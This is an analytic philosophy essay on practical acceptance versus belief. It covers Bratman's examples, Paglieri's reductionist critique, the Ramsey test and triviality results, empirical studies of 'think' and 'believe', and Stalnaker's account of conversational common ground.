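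Bratman's fourth heading covers special relations to particular people. In his example, a close friend of yours is accused of a terrible crime and insists he is innocent despite strong evidence against him. Bratman thinks loyalty might make it reasonable to take his innocence for granted in everyday matters, such as planning a dinner party, where you would not treat the charge as a reason to leave him out. But if you were on the jury, you might well think you should not take his innocence for granted out of friendship.

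The host and the juror have the same evidence, as in the builder's case, but the reason for accepting differs in kind. The builder accepts the high figures to protect himself against a loss. The host may have nothing to lose by striking the friend off the list, but he accepts the friend's innocence because that is how one treats a friend.

The last category covers what people must accept in order to plan at all. A soldier in a war zone doubts that he will live through the day and says so in a letter that morning. He then plans his daily tour of the battlefield, taking for granted that he will be there to carry out the plan. Bratman asks how else the soldier could plan his day.

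He could attach "if I am still alive" to each item in his plan, but the condition would make no difference to most of his choices. He can do something at three o'clock only if he is alive then, so he can leave the condition out and choose as if it were met. The letter is different because he is writing it in case he does not come back. It is therefore reasonable for him to take his doubts into account when he writes the letter and to set them aside when he plans the tour.

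### Supposing, pretending and acting from habit

Bratman denies that this kind of acceptance is mere supposition or pretence. If the builder only supposed that every bill would come in at the top of its range, he could conclude that in that case he would be $2,000 short, without deciding anything. When he accepts the top figures, he plans on being $2,000 short and splits the project. Sanders (2019) makes a similar distinction in *Commitments of Rationality*, where supposing something may be no more than positing it tentatively, whereas accepting it can involve a readiness to treat it as plausible or useful in practice.

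Someone who pretends behaves as if a proposition were true but bases decisions on a different one. The builder might tell the plumber that he expects enormous bills, hoping for a discount, while privately budgeting with the midpoint figures. A host who invites the accused friend for the sake of appearances, but asks another guest to keep an eye on him, is also pretending. A host who had accepted the friend's innocence would also have relied on it when making arrangements that nobody else sees.

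People can also act as if something were true without reasoning from it. Paglieri describes a driver who sets out for a new restaurant and then notices that he has been driving home for some time. An automatic routine had taken over, perhaps set off by a familiar stretch of road. He had no reasons for going that way and had not accepted that home was his destination.

The builder still reasons mostly from his beliefs. Soter, adapting an idea of Bratman's, describes beliefs as the default background of deliberation and acceptance as a way of intervening on it. The builder replaces his estimate of the bills and keeps everything else, including his beliefs about how much money he has and what plumbers do. His beliefs also determine whether the replacement is sensible. As Paglieri points out, if he thought that costs could not reach the top of the range, he would have no reason to plan for that.

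Bratman's filter of admissibility tests options against a planner's existing plans and beliefs. In the example, doing the whole project at once is consistent with everything the builder believes, since he thinks he can probably afford it, and conflicts only with what he accepts. The filter can therefore exclude that option only if it also tests options against what the planner accepts.

### Acceptance as the only background

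Bratman wants a model of practical reasoning with room for both belief and acceptance. Fabio Paglieri's doctoral dissertation, *Belief Dynamics* (2006), went further and made acceptances the only cognitive background of deliberation, though his later work takes another line. Saget and Guyomard (2007), in *Doit-on dire la vérité pour se comprendre ?*, adopt the dissertation's view and give its revision of the BDI model as a formula:

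desire + acceptance ⇒ intention

In the revised scheme, acceptance takes the role that belief used to have. Belief now contributes indirectly, as a common reason for accepting things, and practical reasoning is in principle possible without it.

Bratman holds that the thirsty man's belief that there is a drink in the fridge can guide him there directly. In his dissertation, Paglieri holds instead that the belief gives the man a reason to accept that there is a drink in the fridge, and that this acceptance combines with his thirst to produce the intention to go there. One advantage of Paglieri's account is that the thirsty man and the builder decide in the same way and differ only in their reasons for accepting their premises. The account also covers people who have no opinion, such as a lawyer who has never asked herself whether her client committed the crime.

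Saget and Guyomard also describe acceptance as voluntary, which creates a difficulty. The thirsty man takes for granted that the floor will hold, that the fridge is where he left it and that its door opens outwards, but he hasn't chosen any of these premises. Soter remarks that people couldn't get around in the world if they had to consider every belief they relied on. Paglieri could answer that beliefs become acceptances automatically unless something prevents it, which fits Tuomela's claim that people can accept things unintentionally when they also believe them. But that makes the thesis very similar to Bratman's default background, and it is hard to think of a case where the two accounts would predict different behaviour.

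### One plan from desire to result

According to Saget and Guyomard, the dissertation holds that people have to accept whatever can start their reasoning or move it forward. This includes the claims that some action is a means to the goal and that the conditions for performing it are in place. They must also accept that the goal is achievable and not yet achieved. After acting, they must accept something about the results to judge whether to stop or continue.

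In *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006) arrange much the same items into stages leading from desire to action. In their account, beliefs play the role that acceptances play in the dissertation, but the stages apply to either.

The builder starts by wanting a bigger house. Before he can treat this as something to pursue, he must take it that the house is not already big enough, that it will not get bigger without him, and that extending it is possible. He believes all three. If the council had just refused permission, he might give up the goal at this stage.

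Next he considers what the goal would cost and whether it conflicts with his other goals. At this stage he accepts that it will cost $32,000, although he does not believe it. He decides to have the carpenter build the shell now, for at most $16,000, and to put off the plumbing and wiring, which would cost at most another $16,000, until he has saved the missing $2,000. If his daughter's wedding needed the same money, he would also have to judge which could wait.

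He now has an intention about the future. For Paglieri and Castelfranchi, such an intention consists of a chosen goal, a chosen action and the belief that the action is a means to the goal. He needs to have checked that everything is ready only when he intends to act now. So before work starts, he must take it that the timber has arrived and that the carpenter is competent and will turn up on Monday. He may have doubts about whether the carpenter will come that day, but like the soldier, he accepts it anyway, because otherwise he could not arrange to have the site clear.

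When the carpenter has finished, the builder has to take something for granted about the result. A surveyor certifies the shell as sound, and the builder accepts this, although he isn't certain that the surveyor climbed up to check the roof. The bill is $13,000, which leaves the builder $17,000. That covers even the highest estimates for the remaining work, so he goes ahead without waiting to save more.

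### What stops people accepting whatever suits them

Wanting something to be true is not in itself a reason to use it as a premise. The builder would be happier with a total of $5,000, and nothing said so far prevents him from adopting that figure, but if he planned on it he would order everything at once and go broke. Saget and Guyomard count an acceptance as correct if the choices and actions based on it succeed, and premises that people choose for comfort tend to fail that test.

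How accurate a premise has to be depends on the task. Saget and Guyomard (2008), in *Goal-oriented Dialog as a Collaborative Subordinated Activity involving Collective Acceptance*, imagine Tom asking Laura, who has two postal addresses, whether he should send her letter to 16 Collingham Road, London. Laura may know which place he means, but the letter will not reach her unless the address is correct. If Tom were asking only which of her two homes she preferred, a wrong house number would not matter.

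The premises in the builder's plan also differ in how far they can depart from his beliefs. He can safely overestimate the bills, within reason, but not underestimate them. He has hardly any freedom about results. If he accepted that the shell was finished when it had no roof, whatever the electrician installed next would be ruined.

Success is an unreliable test of a premise when luck affects the outcome. If all the bills came to $24,000, the builder would have split the project for nothing, but he would still be right to plan the same way next time. Bratman asks what it is *reasonable* to accept, and the answer depends on what the builder believed beforehand about the likely costs and what would happen if he ran out of money.

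Belief also returns in the formal definition that Saget and Guyomard offer as a first attempt. Acc_i(ψ) means that agent i accepts ψ, and Acc_i(ψ, φ) means that i accepts ψ with a view to achieving φ. They define the second as follows:

Acc_i(ψ, φ) if and only if (Acc_i(ψ) → B_i(some action can bring about φ))

In words, if i accepts ψ, then i believes that φ is achievable. Acceptance was meant to free practical reasoning from belief, yet this definition includes a belief. The definition is also too weak, because the belief it requires is unrelated to ψ. A builder who already believes he can have his extension would count as accepting, for the sake of the extension, that the moon is made of cheese. The definition omits the builder's own reason for accepting a premise, which is that deciding from it makes him more likely to get what he wants.

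Saget and Guyomard give acceptance the KD45 axioms that logicians use for belief. Axiom D prevents an agent from accepting both a proposition and its negation, but it allows any convenient premise that is consistent with the agent's other accepted propositions.

### When two contexts meet

These axioms don't mention contexts, so they produce a contradiction in the case of the accused friend. As a host, the person accepts that the friend is innocent, Acc_i(p), but as a juror the same person does not, ¬Acc_i(p). A logician could remove the contradiction by writing Acc_{i,c}(p) for "i accepts p in context c" and requiring consistency only within each context. But this gives no guidance for a decision that belongs to two contexts at once.

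Beliefs are in principle easier to combine than acceptances. Someone who reasonably believes each of two things should be able to combine them, although the preface paradox shows that this ideal of *agglomeration* has its own problems. Acceptances need not meet it. For example, someone who did both jobs at Mosterín's toll bridge would gain nothing from combining the two traffic figures.

Suppose the accused friend asks to stay for a month, while he awaits trial, in a house with small children. Loyalty is a reason to take his innocence for granted, as at the dinner party. But wrongly trusting him would be worse than wrongly suspecting him, which is a reason to treat him as possibly guilty, as with the strangers on the street. The host has to give one answer. To decide, the host would naturally consider how likely the friend is to be guilty and how bad it would be to wrong him or to endanger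 the children, and would therefore be relying on his own beliefs again.

This seems to favour Bratman's view, on which beliefs remain in the background when particular acceptances lapse, over the view that the background consists only of acceptances. A defender of the second view could say that the host accepts a new premise for the new decision, for instance that the friend is probably guilty. He might, but he would choose that premise over its rivals because he believes it. Cresto, in *Belief and contextual acceptance*, also distinguishes full belief from contextual acceptance, and models how agents can rationally revise what they accept in a context.

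A single plan can also involve more than one context. The soldier takes his survival for granted when he decides what to inspect in the afternoon. But if the tour offers a choice between an open road and a longer one with cover, he has to consider his doubts about surviving when he chooses, because cover adds no safety for a man who is certain to survive.

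## Whether acceptance is more than beliefs and goals combined

The builder, the host and the soldier each act on a premise they doubt. In *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, Paglieri argues that Bratman's cases give no reason to posit a further attitude besides belief and desire. He distinguishes *primitive* attitudes, such as belief, from *molar* ones, which are stable combinations of simpler attitudes. Van Fraassen's acceptance of a scientific theory is molar, since it combines a belief with a commitment. Paglieri thinks Bratman's acceptance isn't even molar, because nobody has specified which combinations of beliefs and goals the word covers.

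### Bratman's cases without acceptance

Paglieri's builder believes that the highest total is unlikely but possible, and that it would put him in deep financial trouble. He wants to avoid that, so he splits the project. The host and the juror can have the same beliefs about the accused friend and differ only in their goals, since the host wants to be loyal and the juror wants to reach a true verdict. The soldier is convinced that despair would keep him from his duty and is determined to avoid that disgrace. Paglieri adds that a soldier without this sense of duty might reasonably lie low in a trench.

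The man who drives home out of habit is no evidence for acceptance either, because he does not act for reasons again until he notices the mistake and turns round.

The main attraction of this treatment is that it uses only attitudes that everyone already recognises. Paglieri also finds it more natural to say that the builder does not want to risk high bills than that the builder accepts that the bills will be high.

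The treatment works less well for the soldier. His sense of duty explains why he plans at all, but not why he plans to inspect a particular trench at three o'clock. To plan that, he needs some premise about where he will be. Paglieri could answer that the soldier believes he may still be alive at three, and that the plan matters only if he is. This is a good explanation, but it does not involve duty or despair.

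Loyalty explains why the host invites the friend, but it may demand more than an invitation. Soter argues that friendship gives people reasons to accept things about their friends, not to believe them. If so, friendship can require people to think in certain ways without requiring them to believe against the evidence. Someone who wants to be loyal in this way must also keep his suspicions out of his reasoning, which he may fail to do even if he wants to.

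### The builder in numbers

The reduction can be tested with a new set of figures. Suppose each of the three contractors is equally likely to charge $20,000, $30,000 or $40,000, independently of the others. The builder has $110,000, and running out of money halfway would cost him $100,000. Of the 27 equally likely combinations of bills, only one exceeds his budget, the one in which all three contractors charge $40,000. His chance of running out is therefore 1/27, and the expected loss from doing everything at once is $100,000 ÷ 27, or about $3,700.

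One builder accepts that the bills will total $120,000. Given that premise, doing everything at once will certainly cost him $100,000, so he splits the project whenever splitting costs less than that. Another builder maximises expected value and splits only when splitting costs less than $3,700.

| Cost of splitting | Builder who accepts the top figures | Builder who maximises expected value |
|---|---|---|
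| $2,000 | Splits | Splits |
| $5,000 | Splits | Does everything at once |
| $50,000 | Splits | Does everything at once |

Accepting the top figures can give a different answer from the second builder's calculation, so it is not just a quick way of doing that calculation. This does not refute Paglieri, because he never says that people maximise expected value, and the builder he describes does not want to take any risk. It is also easy to find a goal that would explain any single choice. For example, a builder who thought running out was as bad as losing $150,000 would also split at $5,000, because his expected loss would be about $5,600.

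Several choices together are harder to explain this way. Suppose the builder pays $5,000 to avoid the 1/27 chance of running out, but will not pay $5,000 to avoid a 1/20 chance of losing the same amount to a flood. He knows both chances and would state them correctly if asked. A general dislike of risk doesn't explain this pattern. It would make sense if he had taken the top bills as a premise in his planning and left floods out. A reductionist could attribute to him a special aversion to losses caused by contractors, but each such addition makes the explanation more complicated.

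Which builder is more reasonable is a separate question. When splitting costs $5,000, the one who accepts the top figures does about $1,300 worse on average. But if he would have to pay a surveyor $2,000 to work out the odds, he does better to add up the three figures and act on the total. Bratman's builder knows only the range of each bill, so he may not be able to work out the odds at all.

The builder can see without an exact calculation that keeping the premise would be foolish at $50,000. The premise also gets worse as the number of contractors grows. With ten of them, the chance that all charge the top price is 1 in 59,049. If only that combination exceeded his funds, his expected loss would be less than $2. A builder with little time therefore does well to plan on the top figures when there are few bills and caution costs little, and to stop when caution costs a lot.

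Paglieri is right that beliefs and goals explain why such a builder adopts the premise. But once he has adopted it, he splits at $5,000 because of the premise, without consulting the odds again. A reductionist could call this policy an intention to plan from the top figures. Acceptance would then reduce to beliefs, desires and intentions. This is a weaker claim than Paglieri's, since Bratman holds that intentions are more than beliefs and desires.

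### The Ramsey test

Paglieri does think that one kind of acceptance is primitive, the kind found in people's attitudes to conditional statements. In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described two people who are unsure whether p will happen and argue about whether q will happen if it does. They add p hypothetically to what they know and argue about q on that basis. In 1968 Stalnaker turned this into a procedure in which a person adds the "if" clause to their beliefs, adjusts the others to keep them consistent, and considers whether the rest of the conditional is then true.

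The *Ramsey test* has one version for all-or-nothing beliefs and one for degrees of belief:

"If A then B" is acceptable given the beliefs K if and only if B is in K*A.

The acceptability of "If A then B" equals P(B | A).

Here K*A is the set of beliefs that results from revising K to include A, and P(B | A) is the probability of B given A, which is P(A ∧ B) ÷ P(A). Let A be "the carpenter charges $40,000" and B be "the builder runs out of money". If A is true, the builder runs out only if both other contractors also charge the top price, so P(B | A) is 1/9. The builder should therefore find "if the carpenter charges $40,000, I will run out of money" acceptable to degree 1/9.

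It is tempting to say that accepting this conditional just means believing it, to the same degree. There would then be a proposition A → B whose probability always equalled P(B | A). In 1976 David Lewis showed that this leads to absurd results, which is why philosophers call his proof a *triviality result*. By the ordinary rules of probability:

P(A → B) = P(A → B | B) × P(B) + P(A → B | ¬B) × P(¬B)

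If the equation holds whatever the builder learns, it holds after he learns that B is true, so P(A → B | B) must equal P(B | A ∧ B), which is 1. It also holds after he learns that B is false, so P(A → B | ¬B) must equal P(B | A ∧ ¬B), which is 0. The right-hand side then reduces to P(B), so P(B | A) must equal P(B). But in the example, P(B | A) is 1/9 and P(B) is 1/27.

Peter Gärdenfors proved a similar result for all-or-nothing beliefs in 1986. Suppose the builder believes that the carpenter will come on Monday and has no view about the plumber. Learning that the plumber was coming would not change his mind about the carpenter, so by the Ramsey test he accepts "if the plumber comes, the carpenter will come". He then hears that the two share a van and only one of them can come, so he gives up that conditional and accepts "if the plumber comes, the carpenter won't". The news contradicted nothing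 he believed, and on the standard theory of belief revision, such news doesn't remove any beliefs. The conditional he gave up therefore cannot have been one of his beliefs.

Paglieri follows the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb in concluding that accepting "if A then B" is a disposition to believe B if one comes to believe A. Leitgeb calls this disposition a conditional belief, but Paglieri prefers to call it an acceptance because it is neither true nor false. The triviality results do not require this conclusion, since one could instead keep conditional propositions and deny that their probability always equals P(B | A).

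### Acceptance as a conditional disposition

Paglieri extends this account to Bratman's cases. Someone who accepts p is disposed to act on p, or to believe it, when they believe that some condition holds. The host always accepts something like "if a dear friend is in legal trouble and I am planning a social event, I should not ostracise him". He still accepts this as a juror, but he is not planning a social event then. This removes the contradiction between accepting the friend's innocence as a host and not accepting it as a juror. It does not settle what to do when the conditions of two such rules hold at once, as when the friend asks to stay in a house with small children.

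Paglieri calls acceptance in this sense a "transformational attitude", because it concerns how a mind passes from one state to another. Engel (1999), in *Dispositional Belief, Assent, and Acceptance*, had also connected acceptance with dispositions, describing acceptances as further layers of dispositional attitudes, though with voluntary elements.

Paglieri's step from conditional statements to Bratman's cases is doubtful. He holds that the triviality results also apply to the host's rule, but he words that rule as an instruction, "do not ostracize him/her", and an instruction has no probability. The host's attitude to the rule looks more like a conditional intention.

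The definition also covers too much. A woman who thinks it is dry outside would believe it was raining if she heard drops on the window. She is disposed to believe it under a condition, but it would be strange to say she accepts that it is raining. A better definition might require that the person already believes the condition holds, and that the condition is a reason to use p, not evidence that p is true. This would fit the lawyer, who has taken the case and owes the client a defence. But it would rely on the difference between practical reasons and evidence, which already distinguishes acceptance from belief without conditionals.

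### Acting on a belief "no matter what"

For Paglieri, believing p means being ready to act on p "no matter what". The lawyer does not act on the client's guilt in court, so by Paglieri's definitions the lawyer accepts the client's guilt outside court and the client's innocence inside it, but believes neither. This is awkward for Paglieri, who had objected to Stalnaker that people sometimes do not act on what they believe.

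The claim is more plausible for the builder who maximises expected value. He uses his belief that the chance of running out is 1/27 whenever it is relevant, in planning or betting, and weighs it against what is at stake. But he has no use for acceptance. For people who sometimes set their beliefs aside, it is more accurate to say that they act on a belief *unless* something leads them not to. Whether a belief guides them then depends on a condition too, and belief differs from acceptance because it guides people by default, as Bratman holds.

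Paglieri says his view would be refuted by a single example of acceptance that neither depends on particular circumstances nor reduces to belief. Alston's unconvinced Christians seem to be such an example, because they rely on the central doctrines in every part of their lives. Paglieri could reply that they do believe the doctrines, since they act on them in all circumstances, but that would not explain their lack of conviction. He could also say that their acceptance depends on their resolve. But any policy lasts only as long as someone keeps to it, so no example could then refute him.

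Soter describes a difference that Paglieri's definitions leave out. Someone who accepts p without believing it might reason and act exactly as a believer would, but unlike the believer, she would have to keep stopping her own belief or uncertainty from having its usual effects. Soter calls this "gating" and compares it with controlling the effects of an emotion after it has arisen. On this view, the parts of acceptance include repeated acts of mental control as well as beliefs and goals.

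### Proust on the norms of acceptance

Joëlle Proust, a philosopher who studies how people monitor their own thinking, defends acceptance in a different way. In an interview with Marshall, she distinguishes *epistemic acceptance*, which rests on a person's best judgement, from *strategic acceptance*, which is a practical decision about what to rely on given the risks and benefits.

Epistemic acceptance can have different standards, such as accuracy, exhaustiveness or coherence. Someone checking a memo for accuracy should leave out uncertain facts, but someone checking that it is exhaustive should include them. A person who has left a shopping list at home may prefer to reconstruct it exhaustively. People can also accept a syllogism as coherent without caring whether it is true. In Proust's view, a person's purpose determines which standard applies but not whether they have met it. If the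 shopper forgets the milk, the reconstructed list is incomplete even if the shop turns out to have none. Proust thinks Cohen and Stalnaker were right that purposes affect how people accept things, but wrong to infer that purposes can relax the standards.

On this account, the builder takes two steps. First he accepts a list of possible totals, from $60,000 to $120,000, and his finances have no bearing on whether the list is complete. Then he decides which total to plan on. He would go wrong at the first step if he left out $120,000 because he could not afford it, and at the second if he planned on $120,000 when splitting cost $50,000. Likewise, the lawyer's defence has to be coherent even if it is false, and a contradiction in it is a fault even if the jury does not notice.

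Proust thus holds acceptance to standards other than truth, which is a reason not to treat it as a kind of belief. But Paglieri could say that the builder wants a complete list and believes he has one, and that the second step is just the weighing of risks that Paglieri had already described. Proust shows how to keep acceptance as an attitude without letting convenience decide what counts as correct, but does not show that beliefs and goals are insufficient.

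### "Think" and "believe"

Psychologists have tested whether people without philosophical training recognise more than one attitude of this kind. Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen, in *Does "Think" Mean the Same Thing as "Believe"?*, predicted that Americans would use "believe" for religious convictions and "think" for matters of fact. They first searched a collection of more than 520 million words of American English. Forms of "think" were about six times as common as forms of "believe", but "that God is" followed "believe" 47 times and "think" only 13 times.

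They then asked 75 adults to complete sentences such as "Zane _____ that Jesus turned water into wine" with one verb or the other. Participants chose "believe" for 89 per cent of the religious sentences and 18 per cent of the factual ones. When another 80 people could write any word they liked, the figures were 51 and 8 per cent.

This last experiment supports only half of the prediction. Participants used "think" no more for facts than for religion, in about 15 per cent of the sentences in each case. They used some word other than "think" or "believe" in 77 per cent of the factual sentences and 34 per cent of the religious ones. For well-known facts, nearly half of the answers were forms of "know".

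A further experiment, with 69 people, kept the content of the belief the same and varied the reason for it. In the stories, Terry refuses aspirin because her church teaches that prayer cures illness, while Kerry refuses it because it has never helped her headaches. Participants had to choose whether each woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure. They chose "believes" in 74 per cent of the religious stories and 38 per cent of the non-religious ones. The content of the belief cannot explain this difference, but the mention of a church might have brought the word "believe" to mind.

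In *To Believe Is Not to Think*, Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann repeated the three experiments in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, using local counterparts of the two verbs. The experiments had 344, 388 and 328 participants. In the first two, people in all five countries used "believe" or its counterpart more for religious sentences. In the third, which used the paired stories, the overall effect was half as large as in the first (a regression coefficient of 0.10 against 0.20) and absent in rural Ghana. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that the result in rural Ghana may be an accident of the experiment, or that many Ghanaians hold religious ideas in a more matter-of-fact way.

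They also argue that "believe" does not simply signal doubt, because participants did not use it more for obscure facts than for familiar ones. The philosopher Neil Levy holds that religious beliefs are ordinary factual beliefs about supernatural things. He could still say that speakers choose "believe" to indicate where a belief came from rather than to indicate a different attitude.

In *Evidence for multiple kinds of belief in theory of mind*, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo used some non-religious stories, including one much like Bratman's case of the accused friend. Adam hears a rumour that his friend John stole from a humanitarian organisation. In both versions of the story, Adam currently holds that John is innocent. In one he cares most about the truth and would change his mind if he saw strong evidence, while in the other he wants to be loyal and would resist the evidence.

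Across four pairs of stories and 383 participants, the odds of choosing "believes" over "thinks" were about 2.4 times as high when the character had a motive such as loyalty or faith. The odds of choosing "decided to believe" over "decided whether to believe" were about 2.7 times as high. These differences remained after Vesga and colleagues controlled for the certainty that participants attributed to the character.

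In a second study, 721 participants considered two people who agreed on a claim, for example that there is alien life on Earth, but one said "I believe" and the other "I think". Participants thought the one who said "I think" was more likely to change their mind if shown contrary evidence. A third study found that such differences also affected what participants expected people to do, such as bet money on a claim or post about it online.

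People therefore seem to recognise an attitude that serves loyalty or faith and can partly be chosen. It resembles acceptance in these respects, although the everyday word for it is "believe". But Adam differs from Bratman's host, who could doubt his friend's innocence and would set aside the premise that his friend is innocent if he were on a jury. Unlike the lawyer, none of the characters in the published examples relies on something they privately think false. The studies also measure how people describe other minds, which Vesga and colleagues regard as only indirect evidence about those minds. A more direct test would be to give people the builder's choices and check whether those who plan on the top bills keep splitting when it costs more than the risk is worth, and whether they overlook equally serious risks that they have not taken as premises.

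## Common ground: what is accepted for the purpose of a conversation

People in a conversation have to decide together what to take for granted, whereas the builder can decide alone. If Alice says "She did it", Bob can follow her only if both of them take it as settled who "she" is and what happened. Paul Grice used the term *common ground* for this shared background in lectures in 1967, and Stalnaker has worked since the 1970s on what sort of attitude it involves.

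### Common belief as a first model

Stalnaker begins with the simplest conversations, in which people talk to inform others. A speaker wants her hearer to recognise what she is trying to get across, so she has to rely on information that the hearer has and can tell she is relying on. Suppose Alice has heard that Bob applied for a job, but Bob doesn't realise she knows. If she asks "Did you get it?", he may well wonder what she means. If it is common belief between them that he applied, he will probably understand at once.

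This is why Stalnaker starts from common belief. A speaker *presupposes* whatever she believes to be common belief. If B_a means "Alice believes that" and C means "it is common belief that", then Alice presupposes p when B_a C p is true. In the logic Stalnaker uses, p is common belief exactly when everyone in the group believes that it is. So if Alice and Bob presuppose different things, at least one of them is wrong about what is common belief, and Stalnaker calls the context *defective*.

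### Accommodation

Alice gets out of a meeting by saying "I have to pick up my sister at the airport". Bob did not know that she had a sister, and Alice knew this. She seems to be presupposing something that is not common belief, yet nothing has gone wrong. David Lewis called this *accommodation*. If what someone says requires a presupposition that is missing, the presupposition normally comes into existence.

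Stalnaker explains this as an ordinary change of belief. That Alice has a sister needs to be common belief only at the moment after she has spoken and before Bob has accepted or rejected what she said. By then it is common belief that Alice takes it to be common belief that she has a sister, because both of them heard her speak that way. Bob also believes that she has one, since people generally know whether they have a sister. These two facts are enough to make it common belief that she has a sister, because each level of common belief is a chain such as "Bob believes that Alice believes that Bob believes that she has a sister". Any chain that includes Alice follows from the first fact, and any chain that includes only Bob reduces to his belief that she has a sister. Alice was therefore right to presuppose it, and neither of them had to pretend anything.

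Accommodation has limits. García-Carpintero (2014), in *Accommodating Presuppositions*, imagines the speaker saying "my lover" instead of "my sister". The hearer might well interrupt with "Hey, wait a minute". Accommodation also fails when the hearer cannot tell what is missing. For example, it would be odd to say without any context that Sam is having dinner in New York tonight too. Everyone would grant that somebody else is dining there, but "too" refers back to particular people, and the hearer does not know whom the speaker has in mind.

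### From belief to acceptance

In an example by the linguist Kai von Fintel, a daughter tells her father she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle next week. The father has never heard of a fiancé. Stalnaker suggests that she may be inviting him to pretend that the engagement is old news, so that they don't have to talk about it.

Many other conversations rest on premises that at least one participant does not believe. Two economists may assume for an afternoon that the price of oil will stay the same. A debater may grant a claim to see where it leads, and a disciplinary panel may presume a colleague innocent because fairness requires it. People also let small mistakes pass because correcting them would be rude or interrupt the conversation. In each case, the participants use the premise just as they would use a common belief.

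Stalnaker therefore replaces belief, at the base of the definition, with acceptance in his broad sense, which covers any way of treating a proposition as true. Under his 2002 definition, p is common ground in a group if:

- everyone accepts p for the purpose of the conversation;
- everyone believes that everyone accepts p;
- everyone believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts p, and so on.

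Only the first level involves acceptance, and all the higher levels involve belief. Stalnaker's reason is that people can communicate while treating a falsehood as true, but only if each can tell that the others are doing so. An economist who merely imagined that her colleague was treating the oil price as fixed would misread his forecasts. García-Carpintero adds that belief is linked to behaviour in the way an explanation requires.

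Stalnaker admits an exception even at the higher levels. A desperate traveller who doesn't know the local language may ask a stranger in English for a public toilet, without believing that the stranger will understand. The traveller acts as if English were common ground and hopes that it will turn out to be.

Stalnaker's later book *Context* (2014) seems to allow for the traveller. According to Green's *Conversation and common ground* (2016), the book defines p as common ground when both parties accept p, both accept that both accept p, and so on. Stalnaker adds that belief and common belief are the "default settings". People normally accept something in conversation because they believe it, and they need a special reason to accept it without believing it. Bart Geurts's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as a pluralist account,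 on which common ground consists mostly of mutual beliefs, along with some things that people accept together but do not all believe.

### The father and the baby

Stalnaker uses the following example to show how common ground can differ from common belief. Bob is holding his baby daughter, and Alice asks him, "How old is he?" Suppose Alice thinks it is obvious to both of them that the baby is a boy, while Bob does not know what Alice can tell from looking. In the table, "accepts" means "accepts for the purpose of the conversation".

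| Moment | Alice believes | Alice accepts | Alice presupposes | Bob believes | Bob accepts | Bob presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | Boy | Boy | Boy | Girl | Girl | Neither |
| Just after the question | Boy | Boy | Boy | Girl | Girl | Neither |
| Bob says "Ten months" and lets the mistake pass | Boy | Boy | Boy | Girl | Boy | Boy |
| Bob says "She's ten months" and Alice takes the hint | Girl | Girl | Girl | Girl | Girl | Girl |

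The question changes nothing in the table, but Bob learns from it what Alice is presupposing. In the airport case, that was enough for him to accommodate her presupposition because he believed her. Here he knows she is wrong, so he cannot accommodate it by coming to believe her.

Bob can correct Alice's mistake about the baby's sex by saying "It's a girl", or he can say "She's ten months" and leave Alice to accommodate him. Either way, common ground and common belief end up matching each other. Bob can also let the mistake pass and accommodate Alice by accepting something he does not believe. Stalnaker thinks this is reasonable when the mistake makes no difference to the purpose of the conversation. It probably makes none if Alice is a stranger on a bus, but if she is a nurse filling in a form, Bob has to correct her.

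When Bob lets it pass, the 2002 definition is met at every level. Both accept that the baby is a boy, and both believe that they both accept it, although Alice is wrong about why Bob accepts it. They now presuppose the same thing, so the context is no longer defective, even though what they presuppose is false.

The case also raises a problem for Stalnaker's broad sense of acceptance, in which believing something is one way of accepting it. In that sense, Bob accepts that his baby is a girl because he believes it, and accepts that she is a boy because he is going along with Alice. But Stalnaker assumes that acceptance has the same logic as belief, which rules out accepting both. So acceptance "for the purpose of the conversation" must exclude some of what Bob believes. He must be able to believe that his baby is a girl without accepting it in this conversation, much as the builder left his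 best estimate of the bills out of his planning.

### Assertion as a proposal

Stalnaker represents what the parties treat as shared by a *context set*, the set of possible worlds that are compatible with all of it. An assertion is a proposal to make this set smaller. If nobody objects, the worlds in which the assertion is false drop out. Almotahari and Glick (2011), in *Context, Content, and Epistemic Transparency*, describe the operation as set intersection:

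new context set = old context set ∩ the worlds in which the assertion is true

Suppose Alice can see that the baby is eight, nine, ten or eleven months old. With two sexes and four ages, there are eight possible worlds. Once Bob has accepted "he", only the four worlds with a boy are left. His answer, "Ten months", removes three of these and leaves the one with a ten-month-old boy. The actual world, which has a ten-month-old girl, is no longer in the set, but Alice has still learned the baby's age, which is what she wanted to know.

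Sometimes the hearers don't know which proposition the speaker has expressed. In an example that Almotahari and Glick take from John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor, people know that either Bill or Ben is alone in a room, but not which. Someone points to the room and says "He is on fire". If Bill is in the room, this means that Bill is on fire, and if Ben is, it means that Ben is. The hearers can't tell which of these propositions to add to the common ground. On Stalnaker's solution, they keep each world in which the sentence, *as uttered in that world*, would be true. Two of the four possibilities remain, one in which Bill is in the room and on fire, and one in which Ben is. The hearers still don't know who is in the room, but they know that he is on fire.

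A set of possible worlds is not enough to represent common ground. Geurts uses the term *container view* for the idea that common ground is just such a set, and notes that this was Stalnaker's original account. If Betty and Barney each happen to think that it will stay dry today, the set representing this may be the same as if they had agreed on it, so the set alone can't distinguish common ground from coincidence. The container view also treats promises like assertions. If Barney promises to mow the lawn, his promise removes the worlds in which he doesn't mow it, just as it would if he had only predicted that he would.

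The linguist Barbara Abbott makes the more basic objection that an assertion need not give new information. People often say things their hearers already know, and there is nothing wrong with that. Someone who remarks to a neighbour that it's a beautiful day, while both of them are standing in the sun, removes no worlds from the context set. A defender of Stalnaker's account could say that such remarks are exceptions, made to be friendly. It also helps the defence that Stalnaker did not offer his account as a strict definition. García-Carpintero (2015) points out in *Contexts as Shared Commitments* that Stalnaker allowed that other acts are proposals of the same kind. But the remark about the weather seems to be an ordinary assertion. If it is, then although assertions often shrink the context set, doing so can't be what makes them assertions.

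Abbott also argues that Stalnaker's treatment of accommodation makes it hard to tell presupposing from asserting. In the airport case, Bob learns about the sister and the trip from the same sentence. Stalnaker replied in 2008 that hearers can reject an assertion, but accommodated information reaches them indirectly, with no straightforward way to reject it. If Bob says "You don't have to, she can take a bus", he rejects Alice's assertion, but it remains common ground that she has a sister.

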